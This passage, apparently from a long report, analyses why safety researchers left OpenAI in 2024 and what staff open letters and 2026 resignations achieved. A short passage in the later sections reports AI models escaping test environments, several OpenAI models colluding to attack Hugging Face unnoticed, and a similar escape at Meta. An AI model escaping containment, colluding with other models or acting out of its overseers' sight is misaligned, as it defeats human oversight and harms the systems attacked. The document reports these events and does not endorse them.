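Some of these people would have left in any year. At the 21% yearly attrition rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's research and engineering staff, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in eight months, whereas Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 left.

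Contagion as weak as it was in the shops that Sajjadiani and colleagues studied would not fill the gap. If each departure leads on average to *m* others, and those lead to others at the same rate, then *n* initial departures produce a total of

*n*/(1 − *m*).

If *m* were 0.23, as in the shops, four or five departures would grow to about six. Contagion alone could raise them to 14 only if *m* were about 0.7, three times as high.

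These figures are rough because Kokotajlo was estimating, the 21% comes from 2025 data, and the 14 may include the two researchers OpenAI dismissed. Still, even 12 departures would be far more than usual. Either influence was much stronger in this small group than among shop workers, or something else led many of them to leave.

OpenAI's total headcount rose sharply in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. But several senior people outside safety also left, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew.

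### Three resignations in about a day

Krueger had not heard about Sutskever's and Leike's resignations when she quit, although the three were close enough together to suggest that one led to another. "I made my decision independently," she wrote, adding that she shared their concerns. This is the clearest sign in the episode that people were reacting separately to the same conditions. Earlier departures or colleagues who were talking about leaving could still have influenced her.

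Her decision to speak publicly may have been less independent than her decision to resign. She resigned on 14 May but did not post about it until 22 May. In between, Leike publicly criticised the company, and Altman apologised for the contract terms that kept former staff quiet. This fits the expectation that other people's example influences speaking out more than quitting.

Leike's exit is the best evidence that one departure influenced another. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company. The timing is consistent with this, since Leike announced his resignation shortly after Sutskever did. But someone who quits that quickly was almost certainly close to quitting already, and Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time. Sutskever's exit may have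 affected when Leike left more than whether he left. Partners had a similar effect in the French laboratory experiment.

Sutskever had made no public argument for Leike to follow. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and Hetzner (2024) read his statement as suggesting that he wasn't leaving over safety. His praise is hard to interpret because he had wanted the board to fire Altman six months earlier, and because anyone leaving OpenAI in May 2024 still risked losing their shares if they criticised the company.

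Leike may have left because losing Sutskever had made his job harder, rather than because he was copying Sutskever or had learned anything new about the danger. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough standing in the company to win arguments over the team's computing power. He had been absent since November, so the team had already lost most of his help, but his resignation ended any hope that he would come back.

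### What Leike's statement told his colleagues

On 17 May, Leike published a longer explanation. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his disagreements with OpenAI's leaders had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models.

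The head of alignment's team already knew about the shortage of computing power, because McGrew had told them when executives turned down their requests. Staff elsewhere in the company may not have known. Nearly everyone learned that the head of alignment had given up on fixing these problems from inside and was willing to say so publicly. That gave employees common knowledge of a dispute that many had probably known about only in part.

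Leike ended the statement by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change the culture and that he was counting on them. The statement contained no call for others to leave, and a colleague who took it literally would have stayed and argued for change.

None of the later explanations in the table gives the statement as a reason for leaving. Ngo wrote of unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months", a period that began with Altman's firing. In the posts that Nolan quoted, Adler wrote about competition between labs, which he said pushed even a responsible company to speed up. One farewell message probably echoed Leike's wording. He had told staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building", and about half a year later Campbell advised colleagues to "act with appropriate gravitas", but she gave other reasons for leaving.

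The people who gave this testimony may have overlooked or played down a colleague's influence, since many people like to think they make up their own minds. Kirchner, Burns and others who left soon after Leike are the people he was most likely to have influenced, but they said much less in public about why they left.

The timing of the resignations doesn't settle the question either, because two other things happened on 17 May. *Vox* revealed the exit contracts, and OpenAI's decision to close the Superalignment team became public. Someone who resigned in June could have been responding to any of the three.

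Markov's account shows how much the contracts could matter. At a staff meeting, Altman denied knowing about the threat to people's shares. According to Futurism, papers Altman had signed convinced Markov that he had lied to employees and was "very likely" lying about other important matters. Former employees had helped to expose the contracts, so they influenced Markov's beliefs by revealing evidence rather than by setting an example.

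### Broken promises and lost trust

The dispute over computing power is the most specific shared cause. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said nobody told the team whether this meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. Tech Brew relayed a 2026 *New Yorker* report that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%.

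Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the beginning. If it dated from July 2023, it can't by itself explain why so many people waited until 2024 to leave. It may have become harder to bear once Sutskever stopped working and Altman's position was secure. A TechCrunch report quoted by OODA Loop said the refusals, among other issues, had pushed several team members to resign the week Leike left.

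But the shortage affected one team, and Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers from various teams who had recently left. Kokotajlo worked on governance and Krueger on policy, so neither depended on Superalignment's computing budget. Loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders could have affected all of them. Kokotajlo said he had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-focused board members "sort of sealed the deal". Campbell testified that she worried the new board members lacked similar experience with safety. Lawfare pointed out that the old board had also doubted that Altman would be candid about safety, so the distrust extended beyond staff who later resigned.

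Hundreds of other employees went through the same crisis and stayed. A shared cause can still explain why only some people left, since those who had joined OpenAI because of safety had more reason to care about the board. According to The Decoder, former employees said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit such people, some of whom had turned down Google or Anthropic. If they chose OpenAI because of its nonprofit oversight, they no longer had that reason to be there once they lost faith in the oversight.

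### When a leader leaves and the team closes

After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, and it made Schulman the scientific lead for alignment. Schulman left for Anthropic three months later. Kokotajlo said that some of the team's members had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, so the closure didn't force everyone out.

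Something similar happened in October, when Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left and the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team. Campbell, a member of the team, could have taken another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified that about half of her team left the company rather than move to another role.

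Her farewell message comes closer than any other statement to describing contagion. She gave Brundage's departure and the end of the team as her reasons for thinking she could do more outside OpenAI, and said "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" had unsettled her. Ngo, who had worked for Brundage, also said he was following him, according to Data Center Dynamics. But Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, and "following" may describe the order of their departures as much as his reason for leaving.

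In both cases, a leader resigned shortly before a management decision that made every member of the team reconsider their job. This resembles the finding that layoffs in shops led to many more quits than resignations did, although OpenAI offered its staff other work. The usual choice between influence and shared cause is also too simple here. If OpenAI closed Superalignment because its leaders had gone, their resignations helped to cause later ones even if they changed nobody's mind. If it would have closed the team anyway, the leaders and their staff were reacting to the same change in the company's direction.

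OpenAI later closed another such group, its mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". By August 2026 Achiam was leaving, in the same week as the heads of safety and ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

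### Leaving one lab to join another

Leike, Schulman, Markov and Jeff Wu all went to Anthropic, so they could leave OpenAI without giving up a large salary, advanced models or the computing power that some safety experiments need. Leike had called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the problem of controlling very capable AI was so urgent, but he could keep working on it at Anthropic.

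His move also changed the choice for people he had worked with, because an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic after May 2024 would be joining Leike instead of leaving him behind. The German employment study by Lin and Mo suggests that contacts like this affect where people move, and each further arrival from OpenAI would have added to the attraction. However, none of the public explanations in the table mentions Leike recruiting anyone, so this effect is plausible but not documented.

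A move to Anthropic is also a weaker protest than leaving the industry. The researcher may trust Anthropic more than OpenAI without thinking it is wrong to build frontier AI, or might have received a better offer. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $157 billion by October 2024, and its rivals were competing hard for the same people.

Better offers explain some exits much more fully than others. Sutskever's new company was worth $32 billion by the time he testified. Murati and the other departing executives took colleagues with them, according to Data Center Dynamics, and Schulman left Anthropic for Murati's start-up in February 2025. These moves show that personal ties can draw people out of a company for reasons unrelated to safety. But a rival's offer can't explain the exits of Ngo, who said he wasn't immediately looking for other work, Campbell, who planned to take a break, or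 Kokotajlo, who left expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

### How much contagion was there?

Kokotajlo did not think the departures were organised. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He still had friends at the company, so his view deserves some weight, though he said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. But people can influence each other without coordinating, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

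Kokotajlo described a slower kind of influence. He said that safety staff were becoming marginalised, and that what counts as a reasonable view at a company is partly "shaped by what the majority thinks". When the most worried people leave first, their views become rarer among those who remain. A researcher who had felt normal in a group of 30 might feel like an outsider in a group of 16 and leave for that reason, even if nobody's resignation had persuaded them.

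In April 2025, twelve former employees signed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure, according to All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Markov, Ngo, Campbell, Adler and Wu were among the signers. The brief does not show that they were cooperating in 2024, because people who leave the same company over similar complaints have good reason to find each other afterwards.

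The evidence suggests that some departures led to others, but fewer than the headlines implied. Leike and Campbell are the most likely cases, and both had strong reasons of their own to leave. Nobody in the table said that a colleague's public statement had persuaded them to resign. Lost trust and broken promises probably made many safety staff ready to leave, while their colleagues' exits affected when they left and perhaps where they went. If Sutskever and Leike had stayed, OpenAI would probably still have lost an unusually large number of safety researchers, but more slowly, and fewer might have gone to Anthropic.

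## What do staff open letters do that a resignation cannot?

Most of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 explained their reasons individually, after leaving. An open letter lets many people object together without quitting. Staff at frontier labs have written several since 2023, and four of them differ a good deal in who could sign, how visible the signers were and what they wanted.

| Letter | Who signed | Names | Request | What followed |
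|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Named | The board's resignation and Sam Altman's return | Altman returned within days |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 7 named, 6 anonymous | Protection for people who raise concerns about risk | Some changes in company policy and state law |
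| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | About half anonymous at an early count | Refusal of two military uses of AI | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day | 867 named, 267 anonymous | Government help in building ways to slow AI development | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but Congress had reached no consensus by mid-September |

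### When nearly everybody signs

In the November 2023 letter, written three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, employees said they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They threatened to do so "imminently" unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated both men. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public that morning, and more than 700 had by the end of the day.

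Signing carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Losing Altman could have cost staff a lot of money, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his firing put that sale in doubt.

Some evidence also suggests that colleagues pressured staff to sign. An employee told *Business Insider* in December 2023 that long-serving staff with the most money at stake had drafted the letter, then phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. The employee said that some had felt pressured and few really wanted to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they went against him. Toner had a stake in the dispute and the employee was anonymous, so we can't tell from their accounts how many people signed reluctantly.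 Many staff had reasons to sign willingly, since the board had barely explained the firing and their jobs seemed to depend on reversing it.

Fewer than 70 people didn't sign the letter, and because the others had signed by name, colleagues could work out who they were. Signing in large numbers usually protects critics, but here it protected the chief executive's supporters and exposed everyone else.

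A signature on a letter that nearly all staff sign is weak evidence of what the signer thinks. Suppose that every enthusiastic employee signs and 90% of reluctant ones do too. A signature then raises the odds that the signer is enthusiastic by only about 11%. Ilya Sutskever signed the OpenAI staff letter demanding Sam Altman's reinstatement three days after helping to fire him.

### Thirteen signers and four requests

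The Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became public. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier lab. He wrote at the time that he had no particular complaint about either employer and supported the right to warn as a general principle.

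The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away vested pay
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- to support open criticism, and let staff voice concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

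These requests were about the conditions for speaking, so the signers didn't need to agree on how dangerous AI was or whether anyone should stop building it. The companies could also grant the requests without changing their plans for the next model.

AI companies and lawmakers have met some of the demands in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". OpenAI had begun to drop its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection for people who publish confidential information as a last resort has made the least progress, since SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the public. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the scandal over OpenAI's contracts, which also created pressure for these changes.

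Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a pattern seen at other technology companies. In this pattern, idealistic employees meet obstacles and eventually speak out, to a reporter or in an open letter. The company then breaks up their team and says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team weeks before the letter.

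### How to sign anonymously and still count

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was seeking the same permissions from Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

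Their letter made an unusually clear argument from common knowledge. It said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the other would give in, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The blogger Reece (2026) quoted another line, which gave the letter's purpose as creating "shared understanding and solidarity". A researcher who resigned in protest could not have created this shared understanding, because the uncertainty was about what the people still at Google and OpenAI would accept.

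The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, had to prove that the signers were real employees without exposing them. They checked that each person worked at Google or OpenAI. For anonymous signers, they published only the employer's name and promised to delete personal details after the check. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half of the first 450 or so signers chose to stay anonymous.

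Checking signers' identities makes the total believable, since nobody can inflate it with invented names. Deleting the records prevents a later leak, hack or court order from revealing who signed. But signers still have to trust the organisers for the short time before deletion, and anyone who proves employment through a work email may leave a trace on the employer's system. Deletion also prevents outsiders from auditing the list later or finding out what happened to the signers.

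Colleagues also learn less from anonymous signatures. A safety researcher at DeepMind who saw "Anonymous, Google" on the list could not tell whether the signer was a close colleague or worked in advertising sales in another country. In an early count by The Decoder, nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google had signed. By the time Engadget reported, Google's count had risen to almost 400, while OpenAI's had barely changed. Google employs well over 150,000 people, so its signers were still a much smaller share of its staff than OpenAI's.

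More than 100 Google AI employees instead wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. A letter to one sympathetic executive gives employees an ally with influence over the decision, but staff at rival labs learn less from it.

The open letter grew to nearly 1,000 signers, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, but it didn't keep the companies united. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater". In March, a few dozen Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual show of solidarity between rivals. Signing the brief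 was a bigger step than joining an anonymous list, and far fewer people took it.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

The largest of the four letters, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. In it, employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. Signers warned that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

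OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. The breach alarmed people across the industry, so some signers may have been reacting to it rather than to one another. However, only one of the 70 comments signers posted on the first day mentions it.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the signatures and comments that evening, when there were 1,134 signers. The total rose to 1,224 the next day, according to the newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Notebookcheck reported 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and the programmer Willison gave 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% had therefore signed by the end of the first day, many of them while the letter was still circulating privately. If colleagues persuaded one another to sign, most of that persuasion happened before the letter was published.

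The table shows the first-day figures and Andrew Trask's rough calculation, which thezvi reproduced, of the share of each company's staff who signed.

| Company | First-day signers | Share of staff | Position of its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Chief executive signed and company endorsed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Chief scientist signed and company endorsed |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Two senior DeepMind executives signed |
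| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Chief scientist signed while chief executive criticised "doom" |
| Others | 18 | Not calculated | Varied |

Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, which gave OpenAI 10,473 employees, more than the company planned to have by the end of the year. The true share of OpenAI staff who signed was probably between 4% and 8%. Trask also compared signers from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone, which overstates DeepMind's participation. xAI, which had become part of SpaceX, was missing from the list.

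Senior people signed at a much higher rate than others. Five of Anthropic's founders signed, including Amodei, as did OpenAI's chief research officer and the heads of safety at OpenAI and Google. Altman and Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, were not among the leaders listed at the top. Below the top leaders, rank is hard to measure because Anthropic and OpenAI call most of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", regardless of seniority. The higher rate may be because the organisers approached well-known people first, or because senior staff worry more, as Samuel Marks said of Anthropic, or have less to fear from a manager.

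Many signers worked on capabilities. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models did more of the team's work every month and that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society". Others were on pretraining teams at OpenAI, and the list also includes recruiters and salespeople. A capabilities researcher could sign without giving up the work or even deciding that it was wrong.

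### Why sign together?

Signing together makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out. Suppose a company would dismiss at most three people over a critical letter. A lone signer could be almost certain to lose their job, while each of 300 signers would face a 1% chance. For someone with $3 million in unvested shares, the expected loss would fall from about $3 million to $30,000. In practice the risk is less even, because a company might target the organisers or the most junior signers.

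In the threshold model, a team of worried people can stay silent because each is waiting for a few others to act. The organiser of an open letter can get round this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once. Nobody then has to be the only critic in the company, and someone who would never have spoken alone can join a list that already has hundreds of names.

The published list also makes the signatories' agreement common knowledge, whereas a resignation shows what one departing person believes and leaves colleagues to guess about everyone else. Organisers have wanted this effect since at least 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated aims included creating common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

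People who sign the same short text can still disagree a lot, though. Colleagues would have been wrong to assume that all 1,134 signers of Pacing the Frontier favoured a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that signers wanted different things. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any controls would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI carelessly could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one made in a panic.

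Low participation can also discourage people. An Anthropic employee who had guessed that half the company wanted a way to slow down would have found that about 10% had signed. The other 90% included people who disagreed, were afraid to sign, disliked the wording or never got round to it, and readers can't tell from the total how many were in each group.

### What 70 signers wrote about their reasons

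In three of the 70 first-day comments, people gave the signatories' agreement itself as a reason for signing, as might be expected if some had signed because of their colleagues. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in rival labs and countries realised others also wanted to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of any future without a negotiated slowdown and called "demonstrating broad agreement" a valuable step.

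All three were thinking about how the letter would affect others. None of the 70 wrote that a colleague had persuaded them, that they had been waiting for someone else to go first, or that an executive's signature had made it safe to speak. A few cited leaders' views to support their own. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, and Jason Wolfe began with OpenAI's stated position on human control and agreed with it.

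Most comments are about the technology and the competition to build it. At least a dozen describe a race, and several say the speed of recent progress surprised them. In the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Google engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) gave his reason: "I agree with the statement." He rejected the suspicion that signers wanted to advertise their products or keep out competitors, and vouched for the sincerity of the ones he knew.

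These explanations deserve some weight, but they can't rule out influence from colleagues. Signers wrote the comments for politicians and the public, so they were unlikely to mention that their manager had signed first. Only 6% of signers commented, and those who signed by name were about four times as likely to comment as anonymous signers (65 of 867, compared with 5 of 267), so the comments underrepresent the people most worried about exposure.

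Fear of public disapproval may also have affected who signed. An OpenAI researcher who posts as viemccoy told followers that signing "won't sit right with everyone", especially those who want AI to advance faster. A researcher with that audience could lose standing with them by signing, even if every manager at OpenAI approved.

### When executives sign too

Right to Warn and We Will Not Be Divided asked employers to do things they might not want to do. Pacing the Frontier asked the government for help, and the signers' employers had little reason to object. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards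 and Encode AI helped organise it.

Critics found the arrangement suspicious. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of using safety to keep out smaller rivals. The signers argued in the statement that a company that slows down alone will fall behind the others. That explains why an executive might sign sincerely, but it also means the signers blame no particular company.

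The mild wording helped attract signatures. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". thezvi thought the text was about as strong as it could be without losing important signers, and that it kept them partly by asking for preparation instead of action and leaving the worst dangers unstated. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, called the text "softpedaling". He objected that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not begin a joint statement by saying how much it could improve people's commutes.

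Some evidence suggests that executive approval made it easier for staff to be frank. About 24% of first-day signers were anonymous, compared with roughly half in the Right to Warn and February letters. The letters differed in other ways, so executive support can't explain the whole gap, but people seem to have felt safer. Signers' comments also went well beyond the letter's text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's current course "insane and suicidal". All three used their own names on a website that their employers had endorsed.

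The 70 commenters complained at length about competition, incentives and the industry as a whole, but only Swante Scholz of Google wrote that "my company" was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody named a decision by their own managers that should change. When leaders share a fear, it becomes respectable to talk about it, but not necessarily to criticise the leaders.

Participation was highest where leaders were most supportive. Anthropic's staff signed at the highest rate, followed by OpenAI's and then Google's. Employees may have followed their leaders, but Anthropic had also spent years hiring people who worry about AI, so its leaders and staff could both have signed because they shared that worry. The formal endorsements arrived only when the letter was published, after most people had signed, so any influence from leaders probably came from the company's known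 views or from employees seeing executives' names while the letter circulated privately.

Sixty-two Meta employees signed the letter, most of them by name, even though their chief executive was openly unsympathetic. On the day it came out, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and argued for making advanced AI widely available. A chief executive's approval is therefore not essential, though Meta's chief scientist had signed, which may have given the others some cover.

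Company endorsements can also require little commitment. Four days earlier, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had backed a letter organised by Nvidia in support of freely available AI models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A company can favour both openness and a way of slowing down, but models that anyone can download are harder to control, and OpenAI didn't have to give up anything to support either letter.

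Leaders' approval seems to have made more people willing to discuss the danger publicly but led them to jointly ask for less. Without executives involved, the signatories might have demanded that each lab slow down or accept outside inspection. Their letter would probably have had many fewer signatures, more of them anonymous, but employees would probably have learned more from it about who was prepared to disagree with management.

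### What happened to the request and to the signers

The government did not respond quickly. In mid-September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that lawmakers remained divided and that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate. The next day, *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported Altman's announcement that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing did not mean stopping. The announcement went beyond the letter, whose signers had stressed how hard it was for one company to slow down alone. But Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic only days before, so the change can't be credited to the letter alone.

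Several signers became much better known that autumn. The first-day list included Coxon; David Robinson, who left OpenAI; and Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed. Evan Hubinger and Marks, who publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, had also signed.

The later departures and public statements don't show that signing led people towards bolder acts. At the yearly rates of loss estimated earlier, ordinary turnover would remove between 24 and 32 of the 863 first-day signers from Anthropic and OpenAI within three months, so it could account for a handful of prominent departures. Hubinger and Marks already had jobs working on the dangers of AI, and might have spoken out in September even if nobody had written a letter in July.

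The dismissals suggest that signing the letter did little to protect employees who dissented in other ways. OpenAI had endorsed the letter, so it is very unlikely to have fired anyone for signing it. Balesni's work with other labs on monitoring was the kind of voluntary coordination that Schulman had called for in his comment, but the company's general support for coordination didn't settle what an employee could discuss with a competitor.

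Some signatories have returned to frontier labs. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI before they signed Right to Warn, appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. Nanda signed both letters while working at Google. Their public criticism evidently didn't prevent them from working at a leading lab, which may reassure colleagues who fear that signing will end their careers in the field.

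To find out whether letters change the people who sign them, researchers would need to compare signers with similar colleagues on the same teams who could have signed but didn't. Even then, the signers might have been bolder to begin with. It would also be useful for the organisers to publish how many of the 267 anonymous signers signed after Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, which they could do without identifying anybody.

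## What did the public resignations of 2026 change inside the labs?

The first well-known resignations of 2026 came in the same week of February, at two labs and over very different complaints. On Monday 9 February, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in *The New York Times* that she had resigned.

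Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He said he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

Hitzig wrote about advertising rather than extinction. She argued that people had entrusted ChatGPT with an "archive of human candor", and she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label its ads and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the company to break those promises because it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

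Sharma's letter probably didn't prompt Hitzig's essay, because a newspaper essay usually takes more than two days to write and edit. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week. They posted friendly farewells, though Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. Hitzig's exit was about advertising, Sharma's was about the state of the world, and the other two may have been dismissals, though Tech Brew saw ethical concerns running through the week's exits. CNN (2026) pointed out that senior people had been leaving AI companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. With so many exits, some will fall in the same week by chance.

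### OpenAI's chief scientist spoke first

By September, worried researchers could cite more recent events. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some testing while they added monitoring and other protections. Several OpenAI models worked together to escape and attack Hugging Face without their developers noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Meta had a similar escape.

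On Sunday 6 September, two days before the year's most famous resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a long warning titled *An Alien Mind*. In it, he recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines much smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert other people.

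Three years later he wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). He hoped and expected that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until developers had agreed on shared safety standards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to prioritize coordination on AI development, and that other prominent people in the industry had said similar things in recent months. Aidan Clark, also of OpenAI, voiced concern before the resignation too.

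OpenAI published the essay alongside a report on how quickly its own research was speeding up. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams no longer held office hours for technical problems because AI agents handled much of that work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Two days later, the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra, its best public model. An OpenAI employee following this news would have learned that the chief scientist hoped for slowdowns but that the company had not yet decided to slow down.

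### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, posted his resignation on X on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had changed companies in search of a more cautious approach. He was now leaving the industry.

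Most people who have resigned in public worked on safety, but Coxon had helped build the capabilities he was warning about. In an interview with *TIME*, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he was asked if he regretted that work. He answered "Definitely" and added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced Coxon's whole post. He thought AI would soon produce superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and he wrote that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his view, many staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it but kept going because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

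Coxon's main argument was about who should make that choice. He called it "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat system. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course existed. He thought there was a better course, because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more achievable. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

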